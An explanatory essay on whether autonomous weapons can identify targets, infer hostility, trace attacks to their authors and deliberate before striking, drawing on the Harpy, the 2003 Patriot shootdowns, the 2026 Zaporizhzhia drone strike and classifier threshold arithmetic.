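# Whether autonomous weapons can attribute threats and deliberate before they strike

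## What has to be decided before a strike

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Landmines and the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship are old, simple examples. Recent versions fly, search large areas and sometimes use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise their targets. Most of the controversy concerns what happens between activation and impact. A soldier who picks a target has to work out what it is and whether attacking it is right. When the weapon selects the target, either people do this work earlier, during planning, or the machine does it, or it is not done.

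### Which weapons count as autonomous

Two definitions frame most of the debate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. As the ICRC describes them, these weapons use sensors to measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and strike when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

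The other definition, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the term to any weapon that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts, because being able to stop an attack is different from choosing the target.

Several familiar systems fall outside both definitions. A person flies a remotely piloted drone and decides when it fires, even if software steadies the aircraft or highlights objects on the screen. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, but towards a target a person has already picked; the directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, but a person decides whether to attack. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous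 Functionalities* (2021), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon finds the target after a person activates it.

That test is less clear about how precisely a person must choose the target. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but selecting a model of tank is too general. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, counts as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles, even though each of the 40 submunitions it releases then picks its own vehicle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July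 2026) presents a harder hypothetical case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that anyone has selected those targets, and the directive does not settle the question.

The same difficulty arises with a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Outlook India (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that people directed the drone to the station and that onboard software then appeared to choose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage; Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The ICRC's definition of autonomous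 weapons excludes those that merely lock on to a pre-defined target, so it arguably excludes this drone if the target was the station, but not if it was the tanks.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on the rules for using it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate in swarms, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If so, Just Security points out, armies are using a weapon that could be autonomous as a semi-autonomous one. By contrast, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 had acted autonomously in Libya, where a 2021 United Nations report described its use without a data link to an operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

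Some definitions require much more of a system. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the philosophers Lundgren and Wood, contrasts the "standard" view, which the ICRC and the Pentagon share, with a "demanding" one, such as a former British definition that required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". That definition let Britain say it had no fully autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood consider politically convenient but a poor way to define the term. They also criticize the standard view as too broad, since it covers landmines and, read literally, combat dogs. This breadth matters little for the question of what comes before a strike, because no person picks the particular target of either a mine or an AI-guided drone. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the UN expert group that negotiates on these weapons similarly treats a weapon as autonomous even when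 a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

### The Harpy

The usual example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries builds to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. The manufacturer's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and says that it searches for, identifies, acquires and attacks enemy radars. The brochure also says "fire and forget", a term the Pentagon applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so sales language is a poor guide to a weapon's category. According to Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a vendor's page, a crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts it with the American HARM missile, which also attacks air defences but is directed by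 a person and has only a short flight in which to find its target.

Before launching a weapon of this kind, people decide whether attacking the enemy's air defences is worthwhile, where the weapon will search and for how long, and which radar signals will count as a match. In flight, the weapon determines whether a signal fits the profile, which emitter to attack, and when to dive. Nobody checks at that stage whether an ambulance has parked beside the radar, or whether a ceasefire began ten minutes ago.

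The longer a weapon searches for a target, the more the situation can change in the meantime. CNAS describes an American weapon, LOCAAS, that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. IAI dealt with the problem differently in the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports that it adds a camera and a human controller, who can call off the attack at any stage.

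### Four questions before force

A justified strike depends on the answers to four questions, and each builds on the ones before it.

1. What is the object?
2. Is it hostile?
3. If an attack has occurred, who is behind it?
4. Should force be used now?

Identifying the object means turning sensor readings into a description, such as a lorry, a radar or an airliner. People get this wrong too. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS blames cognitive overload among the commanders, who were facing several threats at once near a commercial air route.

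Identifying a target means establishing both what it is and whether it is hostile. The first doesn't settle the second, because hostility depends on allegiance and conduct. An army may be driving tanks it captured from its enemy, and a pickup truck may carry fighters or a family. A shape or a heat signature is evidence of what a thing is, but only indirect evidence of whose side it is on.

The question of who ordered an attack arises only once it has happened and the state that was hit is considering a response. In open war between two armies, the answer is usually obvious. It is much less obvious when drones of a widely sold model hit a port and nobody claims responsibility. Investigators then have to use wreckage, flight paths and communications to work out who gave the order, and a weapon's sensors can detect very little of that evidence.

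Complete answers to these questions still do not settle whether to fire. The radar may be an enemy radar, but firing at that moment may still be wrong because civilians are close by or because jamming would be enough. Misidentifying the object undermines every later judgment, but identifying it correctly does not make those judgments right. For example, software may correctly recognise a propane tank when the petrol station around it is civilian.

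In flight, the Harpy checks only whether a signal matches a given type of emitter, which is a narrow test of what the object is. Authorship plays no part in what the weapon does. Its users settle the question of hostility in advance by assuming that any emitter of that type in the area belongs to the enemy. They also decide in advance that force will be right at every moment of the flight.

Lawyers use "attribution" differently, to mean deciding whose conduct an act counts as. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), Gaeta argues that an autonomous weapon's unlawful strike is the act of both the user, for the purposes of a war-crimes charge, and the state whose forces used the weapon. She argues that this holds even when the weapon hits something that nobody intended to hit. In such a case, everyone may know whose weapon it was but disagree about who is responsible for the strike.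 From here on, "attribution" means tracing an attack to its author.

### A working definition of deliberation

Deliberation here means weighing the evidence and the reasons for and against a strike, with a real possibility of not striking. A broader definition could also require understanding or a conscience, but these are hard to verify in a machine and not much easier to verify in a human officer. An outsider can test whether a system meets the narrower definition.

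If a process weighs evidence, changing the evidence should sometimes change the result, such as when a second sensor contradicts the first. Testers can find out whether the process considers reasons against a strike by checking whether any step looks for them. A procedure that checks only how well an object fits the target profile will not detect a bus beside it. Not firing is a real option if the process stops in some of the cases where it should, so testers have to include cases where a strike would be wrong. An unbroken record of approvals is weak evidence by itself, since all the proposed strikes may have been sound.

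The same tests apply to people and machines. An officer who approves one target after another without time to read the files fails them. The Harpy holds its fire when nothing matches, but it also fails because the process includes no check for reasons to spare a radar that does match. Whether more elaborate software could pass is a separate, harder question.

### In, on and out of the loop

Analysts usually classify weapons by the role a person has between detection and attack. With a human in the loop, the system performs a step and waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had automatic modes of this sort since the 1980s, for raids too large for operators to handle one missile at a time. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the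 weapon or can recall it after activation.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one, but these are not agreed legal categories. CNAS notes that the original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required neither arrangement. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that a revised US targeting doctrine uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person initiates actions (carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A person could start a sequence of actions without approving its last step.

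The larger problem is that the labels show where a person can intervene but not what that person knows, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse. Two operators may both be in the loop even though one studies live video for an hour with a legal adviser and the other has a symbol on a map and three seconds to decide. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* reports that a person still releases the force with many loitering munitions, so they do not fit neatly under the autonomous label, but that automated targeting functions already appear to have reduced the quality of the operator's control and situational judgment.

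The label can also mislead in the other direction. A commander who launches a Harpy may have spent days planning the attack, but is out of the loop from the moment of launch. Sources disagree about how much that planning should count. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that the user must understand both the weapon and its surroundings. CNAS gives planning more weight. It considers the combat record of weapons that select their own final targets, within an attack people have started, to be safe over eight decades. That record is real, but CNAS itself attributes much of it to tight limits on targets, search areas and search times.

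### The rules of armed conflict

Four rules of the law of armed conflict apply to these decisions. The main treaty that sets them out is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Some objects are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. Others become military through their use, as a school does when troops move in, and the ICRC argues that generalised target profiles are poorly suited to recognising the subtle, local signs of such a change. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at that moment.

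If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a place of worship, is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions. A human commander can apply them without defining an exact level, but if a weapon fires above a numerical threshold, somebody has to set that threshold.

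Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying a particular radar may drop from large to nil within days.

The rule on precautions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that keep civilian harm low. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, which is difficult with a weapon that nobody can recall.

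Distinction and the presumption govern how to judge what the object is and whether it is hostile, while proportionality and precautions govern the decision to fire. Who carried out an earlier attack matters mainly under the separate body of law on when a state may resort to force.

The ICRC concludes that, since commanders do not know which strike an autonomous weapon will carry out, they must judge beforehand whether every strike it could carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. Sometimes this is feasible. Gaeta cites the lawyer William Boothby for the view that even a weapon unable to tell civilian from military objects is not inherently unlawful if its users confine it to places and times where they know civilian objects to be absent. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 came close to meeting this condition. It lay anchored in deep water and released its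 torpedo only at submarines, not surface ships, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. Its planners could settle nearly every question by choosing where to lay it, which is not possible for a drone over a town.

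## How a weapon identifies a target

A drone that searches a town for targets has to sort what it detects while in flight, and most designs do this in the same order. A sensor detects something, and software either compares it with a target profile or classifies it. The software then gives its answer a confidence score and compares the score with a threshold, which determines whether the weapon attacks or flies on. Later steps rarely correct earlier mistakes.

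### From sensor to strike

Detection means separating something from its background. A weapon that hunts radars looks for a pulse stronger than the surrounding noise. With a camera, software marks a patch of pixels as a probable object. Distance limits both methods. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It reports that the range of automatic recognition in Ukraine has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

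The weapon next compares what it has sensed with a target profile, and designs differ greatly in how they do this. A radar-hunting weapon can use fixed rules, such as whether the frequency, the length of each pulse and the gap between pulses fall within stored limits. Anyone who knows the limits can work out beforehand which signals will pass. Images vary too much for fixed rules, because a tank looks different from above, from the side, under netting or half behind a wall. Designers therefore use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the network processes labelled pictures, and a procedure adjusts the values after each batch of errors until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The target profile is then spread across all those values, and nobody can read it as a list of limits. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted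 in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), says such a system compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

The network's answer comes with a confidence score. Suppose a simple network has three labels (tank, lorry and background) and produces the raw values 4, 2 and 0 for one image. The usual conversion raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to each of these powers and divides each result by the total. That gives scores of about 0.87 for tank, 0.12 for lorry and 0.02 for background. Apart from rounding, the scores always add up to one. If the image shows a combine harvester, which has no label in this network, the conversion still divides the whole score among the three labels, and "tank" may receive most of it.

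A weapon with a threshold of 0.8 would attack the object in this example, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not. Once the attack begins, guidance software keeps the object in view and corrects the weapon's course until impact. Some designs can classify the object again as it grows larger in the frame, while others only track the object they first selected.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces wrong attacks but increases missed targets, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if the scores of targets and non-targets never overlap, which is rare outside a laboratory.

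How much damage a classifier's errors do depends on how many real targets are in the area, which the classifier doesn't control. For example, a weapon might examine 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. If it detects 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects, it flags 9.5 real targets and 19.8 other objects on average, so only about 32% of the objects it flags are real targets. The table shows the same 1,000 objects at three settings; the rates are invented for illustration.

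| Threshold | Real targets detected | Others wrongly flagged | Objects flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | about 9 | 78% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | about 29 | 32% |
| Loose | 99% | 10% | about 109 | 9% |

If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false flags, the share of flags that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). At the middle setting, this share is 98% on a test range where half the objects are targets, but 32% in the field with the same weapon and software. A wider search area often lowers the share further, since it tends to add lorries, tractors and sheds faster than it adds missile launchers.

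A published error rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The Decoder reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones by their sound. If 1.6% of its alarms are false, its alarms are very reliable. If 1.6% of all harmless sounds set it off, most of its alarms could be false on a night with few drones.

A second look helps if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose the weapon in the example had another sensor with the same error rates, and the two sensors' mistakes were unrelated. Requiring both to agree would cut the 20 or so false flags to about 0.4, but the weapon would miss one real target in ten. Two frames from one camera reduce false flags far less, because a lorry carrying pipes that resembles a rocket launcher in the first frame will probably resemble one in the next.

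Somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If the score is the probability that the object is a target, and a wrongful attack is *k* times as bad as a missed target, then attacking has the lower expected harm only when the score exceeds *k* / (*k* + 1). For a *k* of 9 the threshold is 0.9, and for a *k* of 99 it is 0.99. Whoever chooses *k* has to weigh civilian lives against missed targets before anyone knows which lives are at stake. Using a single *k* also means treating all wrongful attacks as equally bad, although hitting a school bus is far worse than hitting an empty shed.

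### Scores in unfamiliar conditions

All of this assumes that the score reflects how likely the classifier is to be right. Engineers call a classifier calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 belong to the class it assigns. Many classifiers are not calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern image classifiers typically gave scores that were higher than their accuracy justified, and that a simple adjustment using held-back examples corrected most of the excess.

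That correction depends on new cases resembling the held-back ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier on images that they blurred or otherwise degraded by increasing amounts. As the images got worse, accuracy fell and the scores became less trustworthy, even for classifiers that had been well calibrated on clean images. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best, but those scores became less trustworthy too. These were ordinary research images rather than military ones, so the size of the effect in a weapon could differ, but any classifier can meet new cases that don't resemble the held-back ones.

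Training rewards a network for sorting its examples into the right groups, but does not teach it what to do with an object unlike any of them. Such an object may still fall far on the "tank" side of the line between groups and so receive a very high score. Networks also learn whatever tends to appear with a label. If most of the training pictures of tanks show them in open fields, the field itself raises the score for "tank", and both a tank in a courtyard and a tractor in a field become harder to classify. Smoke, snow, battle damage, improvised cages on vehicles and a new camera can all have a similar effect, even when no enemy is trying to deceive the sensor.

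The training data for weapons in Ukraine gives some reason to worry, because it may not match conditions at the front. The Decoder reports that the developers of ZIR, a recognition module, trained it on publicly available data. Retraining on images from the front, which an army at war collects in large numbers, should narrow the gap. But the gap widens again when the season or the enemy's equipment changes, and the scores will not reliably show that this has happened.

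### How hostility is inferred

Both Russia and Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so weapons and their crews need other clues to tell whose tank it is.

The best-known identification system is identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar or an aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, and civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes. IFF therefore identifies only friends and leaves everyone else unknown. On the ground, most vehicles and nearly all people carry no transponder.

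Movement is the second clue. Air-defence software measures an object's speed, height, direction and rate of descent, and checks whether an aircraft is keeping to an agreed corridor. An object diving fast towards a radar behaves like a missile, but an aircraft landing nearby can briefly look similar. The third clue is what the object emits. Its radar may be a type that only one side operates, although exported and captured equipment weakens that inference too.

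Crews and software usually combine these clues, and each clue then seems to confirm the others. The combination is reliable only to the extent that the clues fail independently. For example, a friendly aircraft returning from combat with an electrical fault may be silent, off its planned route and descending all at once.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system tracks and classifies objects by radar, and has an optional automatic mode. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both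 airmen in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence published the board of inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board found that the battery's target profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because its criteria were based on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known Iraqi threat, which would have made them much tighter.

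The board concluded that the Tornado was silent because its transponder had probably failed, most likely through a power fault, and that its crew probably did not know. Allied aircraft also used an older, unencrypted identification mode as a backup, but the battery's crew had not loaded the codes for it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked wider air traffic information from which they might have learned that a Tornado was due. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The board judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

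On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot units had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar but killed no one.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It concluded that IFF had performed very poorly, that batteries had too little information about the traffic around them, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war it was in. Patriot did its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. During the same weeks,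 however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the panel put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

If friendly aircraft outnumber enemy aircraft 4,000 to 1 and only 2% of the friendly aircraft fail to answer a challenge, there will be 80 silent friendly aircraft for every silent enemy, so a crew can infer almost nothing from silence. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But a person fired at the Tornado, so adding an operator without better information might not have saved it.

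### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Patriot's failures are well documented because the states that suffered them investigated and published their findings. There is less evidence about newer weapons, and the Russian strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 is the case described in most detail. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone was a small Molniya. After its operators chose the station, its software reportedly selected the propane tanks to hit.

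The drone never reached them. According to The Insider's retelling of the New York Times account, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. No account suggests that the software mistook any of the victims for a target. The drone hit the building because its navigation failed, so the case is poor evidence of how often classifiers err. Even a correct classification would have led to an attack on a civilian site.

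The evidence that the software chose the target comes from the drones' hardware and from the flight. Investigators found cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Times journalists saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. As evidence from the flight, Meduza also notes that the drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

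The hardware alone cannot show whether a drone picks its own target or flies to a fixed point. A missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone at the end. A drone with a Jetson Orin could have run recognition software, but the same computer could also have been matching the ground below with stored images to stay on course. The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same computer model in a Russian cruise missile. The code would show how the drone chose its target, but the public evidence about the code rests on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked on the wreckage. They say that the module was unencrypted and held terrain images, and that they could read in the code which types of object the drone had been trained to attack. No outside laboratory has published an analysis.

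Their account is plausible, and some independent specialists accept it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, the drone was operating in unfamiliar conditions in the real city, and scores become unreliable in such conditions.

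Journalists disagree more about how to label the Russian drone strike than about what happened. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reported for Semafor that experts believed the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe, writing as a weapons technology expert, calls the drone only partially autonomous because people had picked the general area.

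### How common such weapons are in Ukraine

Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, against petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. With most so-called AI drones in this war, however, a person finds the target on a video feed and marks it, and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes this "target lock" in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider article. He says all the systems now deployed keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree.

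Soldiers like the function because it works. According to The Decoder's summary of the CSIS research, it raises the share of small piloted drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, and a module that provides it costs $50 to $100. The hit rates measure whether drones hit what their operators selected, not whether the operators selected the right target or whether software could have done so.

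People choose the target and software completes the attack when Ukrainian forces use the Bumblebee, a quadcopter. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report, describes two crew members who compared the camera image with a digital map, confirmed that a warehouse was the target and then handed control to the software. The drone hit the wall even though it lost its link near the ground. According to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but drones that people pilot all the way were still more numerous and caused most of the casualties.

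Weapons that choose targets themselves have appeared in small numbers, and most of the claims come from interested parties:

- McAuliffe writes that Russia fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in early 2025, and that versions from late 2025 carried no external communications hardware. The technical findings come from Ukrainian examinations of recovered drones.
- Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea that picks targets with no radio link to a pilot, as Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reported. Nobody is mass-producing it yet.
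- Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. McAuliffe cautions that the drones may have been preprogrammed, so it is uncertain that they selected anything.

Other accounts deny that such weapons exist on this battlefield. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached that conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found no autonomy on the battlefield, but its definition requires a system to accomplish goals by itself in complex and unpredictable environments. A drone that looks for propane tanks around one petrol station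 would not meet that definition, although it may well select and attack a target without further human intervention. CSIS adds that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military often calls any unmanned system "autonomous". Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differing definitions, and some may come from when the accounts were written, since the tests multiplied in 2025 and 2026.

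Nobody has published a reliable count of drones that choose their own targets. According to The Decoder, Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones of all kinds it produced that year, and those 10,000 could not necessarily choose targets. McAuliffe still puts drones with such features at a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. The share is probably rising, and Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year. On the present evidence, software that finishes an attack is routine in Ukraine, while software that chooses the target is in repeated combat trials.

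### Objects and statuses

Nearly everything these systems recognise is a kind of thing, such as a tank, a lorry or a storage tank. Kramer gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as typical categories. The law of armed conflict protects people according to their status, which a system does not identify by recognising a "person". A farmer, an army medic, a soldier on duty and a soldier who has just surrendered all belong to that category, but only the soldier on duty is a lawful target.

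More training data cannot help a program identify a person as civilian or military when that status leaves no trace in the image. If a civilian driver and a military driver produce identical images, any program that uses only the image must give both the same score. At best, the program can estimate how common each kind of driver is in such places, but that does not show which kind a particular driver is.

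Some protected statuses have visible signs. Medical vehicles carry a red cross or red crescent, and Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", which normally involves doing something visible. A network could learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag, and a weapon that held fire in those cases would be better than one that did not. But the Protocol prescribes no particular gesture, and the meaning of a person's behaviour depends heavily on what happened before. A man lying still may be dead, badly wounded, asleep or about to shoot. Soldiers who drop their rifles on seeing a drone may be surrendering or running for cover.

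People looking at the same video have the same pixels to work with, so this limit applies to them too. When they have an advantage, it is because they know something the video doesn't show or can wait. They may have watched the building since morning, heard an intercepted call or been told that a village is being evacuated. In an operation that Zelenskyy announced in 2026, Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian force made up entirely of drones and ground robots. The Decoder stresses that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", and that operators remotely controlled the ground robots in a comparable operation in 2024. A force can accept a surrender through a machine when someone is watching through it and can decide to stop.

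### Confining the weapon to easy cases

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept all this and reply that the weapons need not be used where a target's status matters. Recognition is enough if a weapon attacks only objects whose appearance establishes their status, in places where nothing else resembles them. William Boothby uses the same reasoning in his argument about areas without civilian objects.

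In air defence against attack drones, classifying an object correctly gives a commander most of the information they need. Kravchenko's *Ukrainian interceptor drones have learned to autonomously shoot down "Shaheds"* describes a Ukrainian system that guides small interceptors towards Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator picks a Shahed from a live display and orders the attack, and the interceptor then finds and recognises it by itself. A Shahed has nobody on board and cannot surrender, and over Ukraine its type is also good evidence that it is Russian. Removing the operator's choice would still create risks, chiefly to friendly drones and light aircraft.

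The reply is sound for such cases, but it depends on conditions that someone has to check. The sensor must be able to tell the type apart from others, belonging to the type must be good evidence of hostility, and both must stay true for as long as the weapon is searching. Patriot's designers also had a narrow class in mind, missiles that attack radars, but that class stopped being distinctive once thousands of friendly aircraft were using the same sky.

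Confinement works less well when the targets are people. Planners can sometimes find a stretch of sea or sky with no civilians in it, but wherever there are soldiers to attack, some of them may surrender. If the Bakhmut test happened as the manufacturer says, the order to destroy everything in the area relied on nobody there being protected by law, and that could have changed while the drones were in flight.

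Some experts go further and argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. According to Kramer, they reason that an artillery shell or an unguided bomb falls without any check on what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera can make some decision first, even if an imperfect one. This argument is strong when the weapon replaces a shell fired at the same known position, provided that the software can recognise a bus and is set to hold fire when it does. It is weaker when the weapon replaces a drone with a pilot, because the army gives up a person who could have noticed the bus. It is weaker still if cheap seekers lead commanders to send weapons over whole districts that they would never have shelled, because real targets will then be a smaller share of the objects that the software examines.

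## How an attack is traced to its author, and how much time there is

A Shahed over Kyiv is almost certainly Russian, but if one hit a port in a country at peace, its type would be much weaker evidence of who sent it. Several states and armed groups own Shaheds or copies of them, and any of these owners might want another to take the blame. The country would have to find out who ordered the attack before it could justly respond.

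### What investigators look for

Investigators usually begin with the wreckage. Serial numbers, circuit boards and traces of explosive can reveal who built a weapon. But armies sell, give away and lose weapons, so the builder may not be the user.

The launch point is often better evidence. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so a radar that tracks part of its flight can estimate where it was launched. A drone can turn, so the direction it arrives from is a poor guide to where it started. Attackers can also launch from a ship or from someone else's territory. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries inside Russia.

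Intercepted communications can come closest to showing who ordered an attack, because they may contain the order itself. But they are available only if an intelligence agency was listening at the right moment, and the agency may refuse to publish what it heard for fear of exposing its source.

Motive can be assessed without forensic work, but it is the weakest evidence of who attacked. In a false-flag attack, the attacker makes someone else appear responsible, and the best party to imitate is one that everybody already suspects.

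Several of these kinds of evidence mattered after drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants in September 2019. Yemen's Houthi movement, which was at war with Saudi Arabia and had Iranian support, claimed the attack. Saudi Arabia displayed wreckage and blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Months later, United Nations investigators rejected the Houthis' claim, partly because the weapons had approached from the north and Yemen lies to the south. This evidence did more to rule out the Houthis than to identify the attacker.

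### Why uncrewed weapons are harder to trace

A drone has no crew to capture, which helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but the same deniability can also keep the peace. When the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960, it captured the pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. The MIT SHASS article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's view that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone, because the Soviet Union would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion and the United States could have ignored the loss.

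A drone's parts may reveal little about who launched it. The drones that Russia sent over Zaporizhzhia contained a computer that students can buy, and anyone with a workshop can copy a simple airframe. Autonomy also removes the radio link as a source of evidence, because investigators can't intercept commands if the drone receives none after launch.

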